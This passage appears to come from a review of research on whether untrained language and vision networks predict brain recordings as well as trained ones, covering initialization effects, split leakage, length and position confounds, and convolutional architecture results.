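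In a second experiment, the researchers followed one GPT-2 through training on a corpus of 9 billion tokens. Its score levelled off after 2,000 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, and fell slightly towards the end. The model trained on 100 million words in the first experiment had about a tenth as much distinct text, but it went through that text many times and processed about 1.9 billion tokens in total. The comparison with childhood therefore holds for the amount of distinct text but not for the total amount processed.

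The same study tested two untrained versions of GPT-2, and only one could predict brain responses. The first used the default starting weights from the widely used Hugging Face software library and scored well above chance. The second, with all its weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, scored about zero (p = 0.14).

The important difference is probably in layer normalization. Each transformer block rescales its input to a standard size and then multiplies each unit by a weight, the gain. By default, every gain starts at 1 and only the other weights are random. In the second version, the gains were random too, typically about 0.02 in size. Gains that small shrink the normalized activity about fiftyfold, which also shrinks what attention adds to a word's representation from the preceding words. The word's own vector bypasses the normalization, so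 it keeps its size.

The study used the representation of the last word in each sentence, which in the second version would contain little information about the rest of the sentence. That could explain the score of zero, but it fits less well with the researchers' report that the standard deviation of the starting weights had little effect on the score. They suggest that another factor is that some initializations make the representations of different sentences more similar.

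"Untrained" can therefore refer to different baselines, even for one architecture. The researchers conclude that earlier results do not show that architecture alone can capture brain responses, since the starting weights are also engineered. They compare these weights to innate structure in the brain. This is right but incomplete, because the version that scored zero isn't a more neutral test of the architecture. A gain of 1 leaves a unit's value unchanged, and engineers would have little reason to start training from random gains near zero. Studies should report the initialization and treat any trained score no higher than the better untrained one as uninformative, as the researchers recommend.

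The researchers followed that rule themselves. Both untrained versions scored reliably above zero on a second benchmark, based on the time people take to read each word. The researchers decided that success on this benchmark probably had little to do with how a model represents language, and moved those results to the supplement.

### An untrained model built to match the brain

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) make the best case for the architectural reading in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*. They investigated which parts of a transformer produce the untrained score.

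First they changed how they chose the units for the comparison. They located a "language network" in each model the way neuroscientists locate one in a person, by running a t-test on every unit and keeping the 4,096 whose responses were most clearly stronger for sentences than for strings of non-words. In LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, they chose from 524,288 units across all layers. The advantage of this method is that it selects the units before any brain data are used, whereas picking the best-scoring layer relies on the brain data.

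Then they built up a single untrained transformer block piece by piece and measured the score on the three datasets from 2021 at each stage. The vector of the last token alone scored close to zero, even after passing through a feedforward layer. Adding attention, which brings in the other tokens, raised the score sharply. Position signals and a feedforward layer after the attention did not improve it further. Using more attention heads, each of which mixes the tokens in its own way, did raise the score, as did passing the result through the same weights a second time.

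The score was also higher with a standard tokenizer than with one that keeps every word whole. A standard tokenizer splits rare words into more tokens, which gives the network some information about word frequency, and readers are sensitive to word frequency. This increase is therefore hard to attribute to the architecture.

The team also tried replacing attention with a plain average of the token vectors, which is close to the test Schrimpf and colleagues had proposed. The average scored nearly as well as basic attention. AlKhamissi, Bosselut and Schrimpf (2024) had found the same in *A Simple Untrained Recurrent Attention Architecture Aligns to the Human Language Network*, a short precursor of the study. So most of the benefit seems to come from combining the words in some way, which many systems other than transformers also do.

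The team combined the pieces that helped into a model called SUMA (shallow untrained multihead attention). It normalizes the token vectors, applies attention with 512 heads, and repeats both steps once with the same weights. They then tested it on two datasets they had not used to design it. In Wehbe2014, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter*. In Tuckute2024, five people read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences in random order. The table gives correlations before division by the ceiling.

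| Dataset | Ceiling | GPT2-xl trained | GPT2-xl untrained | LLaMA-2-7B trained | LLaMA-2-7B untrained | SUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 0.34 and 0.28 (two experiments) | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Blank2014 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Wehbe2014 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

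SUMA, which is untrained, does at least as well as the large trained models on four of the five datasets. LLaMA-2-7B has a lower average score across the five datasets when trained (0.18) than when untrained (0.24).

Some of these scores look too high, though. On Blank2014, SUMA's correlation is 0.44, while the estimated maximum for any model is 0.16. AlKhamissi and colleagues reply that this maximum is too low because it comes from predicting one person's noisy data from other people's noisy data. That may partly explain the gap, but a gap this large could also mean that the regression has picked up something other than language. Trained LLaMA-2-7B also scores almost zero on both sets of stories, which is odd because a trained model surely carries more information about a story than a random one. The method of selecting and reading out units may therefore suit random networks better.

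Tuckute2024 is the hardest of the five datasets to predict without processing the sentences themselves, because neighbouring sentences are unrelated and the order was random. On this dataset, all six trained models in the study did better than their untrained versions, averaging 0.33 against 0.19. SUMA scored 0.19, no better than an ordinary untrained network.

AlKhamissi and colleagues offer two further arguments for SUMA. One is that it reproduces known response patterns. The brain's language network responds most to sentences, less to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled nonsense, and SUMA's selected units did the same. But the team had selected those units because they responded more strongly to sentences than to non-words in a separate set of examples, so part of the pattern was built in. The pattern disappeared with randomly chosen units, and also with the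 tokenizer that keeps words whole.

The other argument is that SUMA's output is useful for language modelling. With one trainable transformer block on top, perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next word, fell from 60.3 without SUMA to 22.2 with it. With two trainable blocks, perplexity fell less, from 20.2 to 16.5. The combined model also set a record for predicting reading times, with a correlation of up to 0.453, compared with 0.243 for LLaMA-2-7B. SUMA contributed little to that result, because the same trainable blocks reached 0.442 to 0.446 without it.

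### How the score grows during training

In a later study, *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), the group tested the regression on entire held-out topics or stories, so that it could not benefit from having been fitted on other sentences from the same passage. On Pereira2018, this halved the raw scores of trained models and reduced those of untrained models even more. Untrained models still scored about 50 percent as high as trained ones.

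That share is not a constant of nature. In the video game study *Reason to Play*, it was only about 15 percent.

The 2025 study also repeated the experiment of building up an untrained block. Combining words was again essential, as LSTMs, transformers and a plain average all did better than networks that processed only the last token. But position signals, which had made no difference in 2024, now gave the best result when combined with attention. This would be expected if much of the untrained score reflects where a sentence or word occurs. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) traces over 98 percent of untrained GPT2-xl's explained variance to position and word rate.

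AlKhamissi and colleagues studied what training adds using Pythia, a family of models with publicly available checkpoints. They tested eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points over about 300 billion tokens of training, on five brain datasets. The brain score stayed close to its untrained level until about 128 million tokens, rose steeply to a peak at around 2 to 8 billion tokens, then stayed level or declined slightly for the remaining 95 percent or so of training. The curve had almost the same shape in small and large models, and size did not reliably predict the score when the team used the same number of units from each model. The timing roughly agrees with the GPT-2 experiments, in which the score levelled off after 1 to 2 billion tokens.

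The models learned grammar on a similar schedule. Their accuracy on two grammar benchmarks tracked the brain score significantly more closely than did their accuracy on six benchmarks of world knowledge and reasoning, which kept rising long after the brain score had stopped. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that learning grammar drives the match with the language network. But this evidence is a correlation, and anything else that models learn early and then stop improving at would fit about as well. A better test would be to prevent a model from learning grammar while leaving the rest of its training intact.

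Untrained Pythia models also scored above chance on the grammar benchmarks, though not on the others. The paper treats this as a parallel to their brain scores, but sentence length may explain it. The benchmarks count an answer as correct if the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. An untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability, so it will tend to give the sentence with fewer tokens a higher probability. If the grammatical sentences have slightly fewer tokens on average, that is enough to put the score above chance.

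*Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) examined how the layers of Pythia models change during training. The layers separated into a group with simpler representations and a group with more complex ones, and the simpler group consistently predicted fMRI responses better across the language regions. The link between the geometry of the representations and the brain score was easier to detect in larger models.

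## What the untrained language score consists of

Most of the high untrained scores for language come from three datasets and one way of splitting them. Schrimpf and colleagues divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing, as did several later studies, including the one that introduced the shallow untrained model SUMA. In Pereira2018, the regression can therefore be fitted to responses to the first and third sentences of a passage and tested on the second. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* that such shuffled splits reward models for a property that need not involve language. They then analyzed the components of the score that remains under a stricter split.

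### Leakage between neighbouring sentences

Brain activity measured by fMRI changes slowly, and some of it has nothing to do with the stimulus. In Pereira2018, the sentences of a passage appeared 8 seconds apart, so the responses to them share some of this unrelated activity. With a shuffled split, a model can score higher just by representing neighbouring sentences similarly.

Feghhi and colleagues built the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM), which contains no words. They gave each sentence its own row and column in a table, with a 1 where the two meet and 0 everywhere else. They then blurred the values within each passage, so that each sentence's row has a high value in its own column, lower values in its neighbours' columns, and 0 in the columns of all other passages. A regression on this table predicts the response to a sentence from the responses to its neighbours.

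On shuffled splits, OASM predicted brain responses better than the trained GPT2-xl. It accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance that GPT2-xl explained in the Pereira2018 experiment with 384 sentences, and 62.7 percent in the experiment with 243 sentences. On Blank2014, which has a scan every 2 seconds, OASM explained 103.6 times as much variance as GPT2-xl.

The stricter alternative is a contiguous split, which holds out whole passages. OASM scores zero on it, because the columns of a held-out passage contain only zeros in the fitting data. The choice of split also changed which layers of GPT2-xl did best, from the early and late layers on shuffled splits to the middle layers on contiguous ones. Layer scores on the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in the larger experiment and −0.76 in the smaller.

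This doesn't prove that GPT2-xl's score on shuffled splits was mostly leakage, because sentences from the same passage also share a topic, and any brain response to that topic raises OASM's score too. But a shuffled split can't separate leakage from responses to the topic, so a high score on it is hard to interpret.

An untrained transformer can easily benefit from leakage. It receives the earlier sentences of a passage as context and its attention averages over them, so neighbouring sentences get overlapping averages, while sentences from different passages do not. OASM has roughly this pattern built in. Leakage would explain why a plain average of word vectors scored nearly as well as attention, and how SUMA exceeded the noise ceiling on Blank2014 by so much. It also makes the correlation of 0.74 between trained and untrained scores weaker evidence, since shuffled splits can raise both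 scores for the same reason.

The same group extended the analysis in a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, which concluded that interesting connections between language models and brains on the three datasets are "driven largely by fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". In the version published in 2026, Hadidi and colleagues chose a milder title and attributed some of the apparent alignment to these problems. They found eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so. Seven of the eight used at least one of these three datasets. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one had shuffled splits.

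Hadidi and colleagues also retested more than 40 models on contiguous splits. Models that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2, no longer predicted brain activity better than models that read in both directions. Among models that use context, better next-word prediction no longer went with a higher brain score. Models that scored well on one dataset also did not reliably score well on another. The opposite results had been main findings of the 2021 comparison, and they had made it seem that engineers were converging on a brain-like architecture.

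### How to calculate the overlap

The percentages above are shares of explained variance. For a model $M$, Feghhi and colleagues compare its squared prediction error on held-out data with that of a regression that always predicts the mean of the fitting data:

$$R^2_M = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_M}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{mean}}}.$$

They then fit a set of simple features $M$, the language model (LLM), and both together. The share of the language model's explained variance that the simple features account for is

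$$\Omega(M) = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{M+\mathrm{LLM}} - R^2_M}{R^2_{\mathrm{LLM}}}\right)\times 100\%.$$

The numerator is what the language model adds once the simple features are in the regression. (In each voxel, the team used the best subset of the features, so that overfitting in the combined model would not count against the language model.)

Here $M$ consists of two simple features, the length and position of a sentence. In the experiment with 384 sentences, trained GPT2-xl explained 0.0315 of the variance by itself, the simple features explained 0.0147, and the two together explained 0.0340. GPT2-xl therefore added 0.0193 to what the simple features explained, which is 61 percent of what it explained by itself. The simple features accounted for the other 39 percent. The data are noisy, and before any correction for noise even the trained model explained only about 3 percent of the variance.

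$\Omega$ attributes all the predictive power that the simple features share with the language model to the simple features. If long sentences tend to have more complicated grammar, and both the network and the brain respond to the grammar, $\Omega$ still attributes the shared prediction to length. A value of 100 percent therefore means that the network adds nothing beyond what the simple features predict, but it does not show that the network represents only length and position.

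### Sentence length and position

On contiguous splits of Pereira2018, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage (first to fourth) together accounted for 98.4 percent of the variance explained by untrained GPT2-xl in the larger experiment and 100 percent in the smaller. These two features predicted the brain responses better on their own than with the network added. After correction for multiple tests, adding the network did not improve the prediction in any voxel.

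In the larger experiment, the best layer for 6 of 10 seeds was the input layer, which holds only the token and position vectors before any attention or other processing. In the smaller experiment, the first or second block was best for 9 of 10 seeds. The score is hard to attribute to the transformer's architecture because it often peaks before processing starts or just after.

An untrained network can represent length because of its nonlinearity. GPT-2 uses one called GELU, which multiplies each input $x$ by the probability $\Phi(x)$ that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Large positive inputs pass almost unchanged, while negative ones shrink towards zero. If the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output is therefore positive:

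$$\mathbb{E}[x\,\Phi(x)] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\pi(1+\sigma^2)}}.$$

GPT2-xl has 1,600 units per layer and its starting weights have the usual spread of 0.02, so $\sigma$ is about 0.8 and the average output is about 0.20. The next set of random weights turns these positive averages into a vector $v$ that is nearly the same for every token. The representation of token $t$ is then $v + e_t$, where $e_t$ varies around zero from token to token.

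Feghhi and colleagues represented a sentence by the sum of its tokens. For a sentence of $L$ tokens this is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}(v + e_t) = Lv + \sum_{t=1}^{L} e_t .$$

The first term grows in proportion to $L$, but the second grows only as about the square root of $L$, because the varying parts partly cancel. Going from 5 tokens to 20 quadruples the first term and roughly doubles the second, so a regression can estimate the length from the activity along $v$, the common direction towards which an untrained transformer pushes all its representations. This direction carries no information about any single token, but the summed activity along it indicates how many tokens there are.

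The counter depends on the researchers' choice to sum the token vectors. Averaging them would divide $Lv$ by $L$ and remove the counter. Using only the last token, as the 2021 comparison did, would leave a single $v$ regardless of length, and untrained GPT2-xl did score lower with this method in both experiments.

Information about position comes from GPT-2's position vectors, which are random before training but the same in every passage. The third sentences of two passages occupy many of the same positions, so their sums share many position vectors. If only the last token is used, its position vector still reflects the number of tokens in the passage so far, which mixes position with length.

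In Fedorenko2016 every sentence has eight words, so Feghhi and colleagues used the position of each word in its sentence. Again, the untrained network did not improve the prediction at any electrode after correction. On Blank2014 even trained GPT2-xl predicted no better than chance. Hadidi and colleagues replaced sentence length with word rate, the number of words per scan or sentence, and added a signal that rises at the start of each story. Their figure of over 98 percent for all three datasets comes from these features, although on Blank2014 it is a percentage of a score near zero.

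This doesn't explain every untrained score. Pasquiou and colleagues held out whole recording runs for testing, so leakage between neighbouring scans can't explain why random word vectors matched their best untrained networks. Word identity is therefore another simple component of the score.

### How much of the trained score is left

Feghhi and colleagues then added features one set at a time to see how much of the variance explained by trained GPT2-xl these features could account for. The word vectors were static, like GloVe's.

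| Features in the regression | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| With static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| With word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| With sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The largest addition beyond length and position comes from the word vectors, which, unlike an untrained network, place words with similar meanings close together. On Pereira2018, training therefore seems to add mostly the meanings of individual words, and much less information that depends on context. The order in which the features are added matters, though, because each set gets credit for whatever it shares with later sets.

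On Fedorenko2016, word position alone did about 91 percent as well as trained GPT2-xl and accounted for 82 percent of the variance that GPT2-xl explained, so training has little room to raise the score on a benchmark like this.

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets, which are small. They note that noise and small samples may disadvantage large models relative to simple features. Studies of other recordings disagree. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes work by Merlin and Toneva, who found that trained models still predicted activity in language regions after controlling for word-level information and for how well the models predict the next word.

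*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reached the opposite result on three other datasets, two recorded with electrodes in or on the brain and one with magnetic sensors outside the head. No language-model score passed a test that required it to beat several controls, such as random features with the same number of dimensions or the same similarity over time. Known signals, such as the loudness of the speech, passed comparable checks in most recordings. But only 35 of the 414 comparisons gave a positive correlation between the model's predictions and the brain data. This left little for the controls to explain, so the result is better evidence about that analysis pipeline than about what language models share with the brain.

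### English stories against computer code

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) asked whether the increment comes from learning English or from learning any structured text. He trained 25 copies of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, five on each of five kinds of text: TinyStories (a collection of simple English stories), Python programs, C functions, the same C functions in assembly, and the same functions in machine code. All 25 copies had the same tokenizer and training recipe. He left three more copies untrained, with random weights.

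The regressions used the last token of each sentence or word. The test folds held out whole passages or stories, except in Tuckute2024, whose sentences are unrelated, so Parra split them at random. Each score is an average over all 12 layers, so no model benefits from a lucky choice of layer. The table gives correlations, and the increments were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Code | English | Increment from English | Untrained share of English score |
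|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 | +0.057 | 52% |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 | +0.051 | 84% |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 | +0.014 | 74% |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 | −0.004 | 103% |

The shares in the last column are ratios of correlations. Squaring them gives rough shares of explained variance of 28, 71, 55 and 106 percent. Pereira2018 and Tuckute2024 have almost the same increment but very different shares, because Tuckute2024 starts from a much higher untrained score. The share alone would make training look far less useful for Tuckute2024.

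The increments over random weights are also less certain than they look. With only three untrained networks, no increment was statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 tests (p = 0.145 for both Pereira2018 and Tuckute2024). On these two benchmarks, the problem is the small number of seeds, since every English-trained model beat every untrained one. A rank test on that result gives p = 0.036, the lowest two-sided value possible with five models against three.

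The comparison with code is much firmer because it compares five models with twenty. Models trained on English scored higher than models trained on code by 0.053 on Pereira2018 and 0.059 on Tuckute2024, both with p below 0.001 after correction. Models trained on code had average scores close to the untrained level on all four benchmarks. So training by itself does not raise the score, and a code model's positive brain score is not evidence that it learned something brain-like from code.

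Parra also tested the idea that more abstract code would help more, which predicts the order Python, C, assembly, machine code. None of the 60 comparisons by layer and benchmark showed this order. However, the amount of training was uneven, as the models went through the Python files almost seven times but saw only about a third of the assembly text.

RSA, which fits no regression, gave a similar result on the 243 sentences of Pereira2018. The English models' match with the brain peaked at 0.14, while the code models and the untrained ones peaked at about 0.07 or below. But the models trained on machine code had the highest RSA score on the 384-sentence experiment and on Fedorenko2016. Those models were also very similar to one another (a CKA of 0.86 between seeds, against 0.90 for English), even though their activity varied along only about three effective dimensions. Similarity between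 seeds is therefore not evidence that models match people.

The table of features for GPT2-xl makes the effect of English training look clearer than it is. Parra replaced every content word in the stories with a made-up word, always the same one, and trained new models on the result. These models could not have learned what the content words in the test sentences mean, but they scored 0.115, compared with 0.107 for models trained on the normal stories. In another version, he shuffled the word order and swapped content words at random within each part of speech. The score fell only to 0.096, well above the untrained 0.064, although he averaged the scores slightly differently here.

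A model trained on such scrambled text can still learn how common words are, which function words occur together, and which kinds of words a sentence contains. Much of the score increase on this benchmark may therefore come from fairly simple statistics of English. This is hard to reconcile with the large contribution of word meanings in GPT2-xl. The results may differ because a small model trained on children's stories improves its score in a different way from a large model trained on web text.

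Some of the improvement comes from the token vectors. When Parra retrained only these vectors in one model of each code type, retraining on English text raised the score by 0.028 on average, while retraining on more of the model's own code raised it by 0.002. Placing an English model's layers on top of a code model's token vectors did not transfer the benefit. The scores stayed near 0.07 or fell below it, probably because the layers could not use unfamiliar vectors.

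### The protein control

An earlier study, Parra's *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), had seemed to show that models without language training hardly match brain activity. Parra tested three transformers on the 243 sentences of Pereira2018. They had been trained, like BERT, to fill in hidden tokens, but on protein sequences instead of text. After division by the noise ceiling, their brain scores were at most 0.03, compared with 0.23 for xlm-roberta, the weakest of the text models.

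That is a much lower score than the code models got, relative to English. The study had no untrained networks, so it can't show whether the protein models scored lower than random weights. A protein model's tokenizer is made for the letters that stand for amino acids and may preserve very little of an English sentence. The study also read these models through a special token that stands for the whole input instead of summing over the words, so the length counter described above would not arise. Any of these could explain the low score. The later experiment with code avoids the first two problems by including untrained networks and giving every model the same tokenizer.

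The protein study also suggests that position matters. When Parra set the position signals of the text models to zero, their scores fell by up to 0.4, with the largest drop in models that read from left to right. But these models had learned to rely on position signals, so removing them also disrupts much of their other processing.

### Whether language regions encode simple features

A defender of the architectural reading can reply that length and position are part of language processing rather than nuisance variables. If language regions respond to how much there is to read or how far a sentence has progressed, then a network that represents these things matches the brain in that respect.

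Some evidence supports this view of the brain. Feghhi and colleagues found that untrained GPT2-xl predicted the language network better than the visual network or two other large networks, which would be odd if the model's score came from an artefact that affects the whole brain equally. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, which the researchers who recorded it interpreted as meaning being built up. Hadidi and colleagues accept that the responses their position signals predict may reflect position itself, linguistic content that varies with position, or both.

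*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) provides a more detailed test. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. The team predicted each voxel's response from surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a sentence's words are, and a few features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Gemma 2, a trained language model from Google.

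Two of the features that often helped were measures of the number of tokens. They respond to the first token of any sentence, so their average over a sentence is higher when the sentence is short. In voxels that respond most to sentences that are hard to process, adding all the learned features to surprisal did not improve the prediction. In voxels that distinguish abstract from concrete sentences, the learned features improved it considerably. Frontal language regions depended more on surprisal, and temporal regions more on content.

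So simple properties drive part of the response in language regions. This doesn't support the claim about architecture, because the untrained network adds nothing to those properties. On Pereira2018, five features, one for length and four for position, predict brain responses as well as untrained GPT2-xl does. An untrained model also can't supply surprisal, because its predictions are almost uniform.

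Tuckute2024 provides the best remaining evidence that the architecture itself contributes to the untrained score. Its sentences are unrelated and all six words long, so neither word count nor position in a passage can explain the untrained score of 0.274. But the number of tokens can still vary, and Parra read the last token, whose position vector encodes that number. Among six-word sentences, those with more tokens tend to have rarer words. A regression that includes token count and word frequency alongside the untrained network would show whether the architecture explains anything beyond them.

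## Untrained vision networks and the visual cortex

The architectural reading is more plausible for vision than for language, because convolutional networks borrow from the visual system. Each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, much as each cell in the primary visual cortex (V1) responds to a small part of the visual field. V1 lies at the back of the brain and responds mainly to edges and local contrast. From there, activity passes through a series of regions, the ventral stream, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which supports object recognition. One of the first claims that an untrained network can beat a trained one was about IT. This is surprising because one would expect an untrained network to predict V1 fairly well and IT badly, since random convolutional filters already prefer stripes of a certain width and orientation.

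### An untrained AlexNet and object recognition areas

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, compared networks with fMRI scans of 15 adults who had looked at 92 pictures. They applied representational similarity analysis (RSA) to each layer of two designs of AlexNet, the network that popularized deep learning for image recognition in 2012. One was the standard design, and the other came from DeepCluster, a method for learning from photographs without labels. The DeepCluster design first passes each picture through a fixed edge detector, which removes colour and strengthens local contrast. It also uses batch normalization, which subtracts a stored mean from each filter's output and divides by a stored standard deviation, both collected during training.

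The DeepCluster design with random weights matched IT better than the trained standard AlexNet did in four of seven layers. Training improved the standard AlexNet's match in every layer but the first. In the DeepCluster design, training lowered the match in four of the five convolutional layers, with or without labels, and made no significant difference in the last two layers. No network reached the noise ceiling. Truzzi and Cusack concluded that architecture may explain some networks' match better than learned weights do, and that training can make a network represent objects less like the brain does.

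Both designs are convolutional, though, so convolution alone can't explain why only one of them did so well untrained. The most likely causes are the edge detector and the normalization. Truzzi and Cusack reply that in earlier work an edge detector matched the brain much less well than AlexNet. But that work tested the detector by itself, and adding random layers can help a good deal. In experiments by Saxe and colleagues, random layers nearly doubled a classifier's accuracy on small photographs. A more direct test would put the same edge detector in front of the standard AlexNet.

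The statistical evidence is also modest. After correcting for testing seven layers, the untrained network's advantage remains significant only in the first layer. Researchers usually compare IT with a network's last layers, where the untrained network had no significant advantage. The DeepCluster design was also a weak classifier when trained with labels, reaching 35.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.6 percent for the standard AlexNet.

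The study used only RSA. To argue that the effect is more general, Truzzi and Cusack cite Cadena and colleagues (2019), who found that random and trained weights predicted the activity of single cells in mice about equally well. In a follow-up, *Understanding CNNs as a Model of the Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2020), Truzzi and Cusack examined how far perceptual and semantic features account for the two networks' match to the brain. They concluded that researchers need to know why a model is similar to the brain as well as how similar it is.

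### Wide random networks

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner made a broader case for architecture in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). As ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports, they built fully connected networks, vision transformers and convolutional networks, all untrained. They made the last layer of each far wider, in some cases by orders of magnitude, which gave the encoding model many more random features. They fitted these features to recordings from single neurons in V4 and IT, two areas of the macaque ventral stream, and to fMRI responses of people looking at natural scenes.

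All three kinds of network improved with width, but the convolutional ones improved far more, and some rivalled a trained AlexNet at predicting macaque IT. In people, the best untrained networks predicted early visual cortex almost as well as the trained AlexNet and reached about 70 percent of its score in higher ventral regions. If these scores are correlations, as is usual for encoding models, 70 percent of the score means the untrained networks explained about half as much variance as AlexNet.

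In the successful networks, pooling shrinks the map of positions from layer to layer (spatial compression) while the number of filters grows (feature expansion). By the last layer, these networks represent many combinations of local patterns but only roughly where they occur.

Two further experiments tested which parts of the design matter. When the researchers removed the ReLU nonlinearity, the score dropped sharply and widening the network no longer helped. The theory of random networks predicts this, because without a nonlinearity every feature is a weighted sum of pixels, and once there are as many independent features as pixels, further features add no information. In the second experiment, they scrambled the pixels so that each filter received scattered points instead of a connected patch. The score also fell, and widening helped less. Scrambling every image in the same way destroys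 no information, and a fully connected random network would score about the same on average with or without scrambling. The drop therefore shows that a convolutional network's score depends on local structure in the image.

A fairly small number of principal components, the directions along which the network's activity varies most, predicted brain activity almost as well as all the features together. This also fits the theory. As a random network gets wider, the similarities between its responses to pairs of images approach values given by a fixed formula, so the extra units mostly reduce the noise from randomly drawn weights.

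This is better evidence for the architectural reading than anything in the language studies. The three kinds of network processed the same images, and the team used the same kind of regression for each, so information simply carried over from the input can't explain why one kind did so much better. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary in the same journal, likewise argue that structure alone helps explain the match between brains and models. But the result doesn't show how specific the match is. In photographs, the same local patterns recur at many positions, and any system that detects such patterns everywhere will have something in common with the visual cortex. Measuring how much more the random networks share with the brain would require comparing them with simple image features in the same regression.

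Bonner argues that if training on massive data were the crucial factor, changes to the architecture alone could not produce brain-like systems. That is too strong a test of the opposing view, because architecture and training can both matter. Training accounts for the missing 30 percent in higher ventral regions, and AlexNet is an old and fairly weak standard for trained networks. The best untrained network's features were also much worse than the trained AlexNet's for classifying scenes, so the network is brain-like in its regression score but not in what its features can be used for.

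Training may improve a network's match to visual cortex more by changing how it combines filters than by changing the filters themselves. In a conference abstract, *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex do not need to be learned*, Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024) used fixed wavelets (small wave patterns of set sizes and orientations) as filters and let the network learn only how to mix their outputs. This network rivalled a fully trained convolutional network at predicting responses in human visual cortex.

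### Choosing an architecture by its brain score

Truzzi and Cusack had suggested that a quick search for good architectures might be as important as lengthy training. Kuhn and colleagues (2025) carried out such a search in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*. Their evolutionary algorithm keeps the architectures that best match the brain and varies them to produce the next generation. The weights stay random throughout. The best networks scored higher than trained image classifiers on both regression and RSA.

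These networks are untrained because their weights were never updated, but the search still fit them to the brain by using the brain score to choose the architecture, just as training uses the error on a task to choose the weights. The comparison with image classifiers is therefore uneven, because ordinary training uses no brain data.

Part of the winner's lead may be luck. If 1,000 architectures matched the brain equally well and noise gave their scores a standard deviation of 0.02, the best one would score about 0.065 too high on average. Testing the winner on new images and new people removes this error. A real advantage would survive this test, but it would still come from the brain data that guided the search. The same issue applies to SUMA, the shallow language model, because its designers kept the components that increased its brain score.

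The search is a mild form of fitting, however. Picking one architecture out of a million takes at most 20 bits of information from the brain data, whereas training can adjust millions of weights. Even so little information was enough to beat trained classifiers. The architectures that Kuhn and colleagues selected for late ventral regions also became competitive at classifying images once trained, which suggests that the search found something useful for recognizing objects.

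They conclude that hierarchical structure is a fundamental mechanism of primate vision, because clear hierarchies emerged in the winning networks. But comparing architecture with training would require running the same search over trained networks and testing both winners on people and brain regions not used in the search. The selected network is also a poor untrained baseline for any other model, because its architecture is different.

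### The case for training

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of measure and studied the same brain region as Truzzi and Cusack, but got a different result. They compared nine network designs, with 8 to 201 layers, on 62 pictures of objects. The trained networks accounted for 57 percent more of the explainable variance in IT than the untrained ones, so the untrained networks had about 64 percent of the trained score. Truzzi and Cusack's standard AlexNet fits this pattern, since training improved it too, but their DeepCluster design does not.

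Storrs and colleagues also tested the effect of reweighting the features. Plain RSA takes a network's distances as they are, so a network can score badly because it has the right features in the wrong proportions. The team fitted weights for the principal components of each layer, then for the layers, and tested the result on other images and other people. Reweighting improved the match by 124 percent, more than training did. An increase in a plain RSA score can therefore come from new features or from a better balance among existing ones.

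After training and fitting, all nine designs did about equally well, but in the experiments of Kazemian and colleagues, architecture made a large difference before training. These results are compatible if different architectures learn similar features during training. In that case, a high untrained score would show that a network starts closer to the brain, but it might not remain closer after training.

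Human behaviour is harder for untrained networks to match than brain recordings are. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf found that some untrained networks scored above zero on matching neural recordings but near zero on matching human behaviour. This contrast is useful because a network cannot rely on a regression fitted to brain responses when it has to make the same object recognition errors as people.

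Untrained networks also help explain why different trained networks resemble one another. Chen and Bonner's untrained networks already shared some dimensions, so finding the same dimension in many networks doesn't prove that they learned it. But the dimensions shared by the trained versions were more closely linked to brain activity, and training must account for that difference because the architecture and the images were the same.

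### An advantage in V1 that depends on image size

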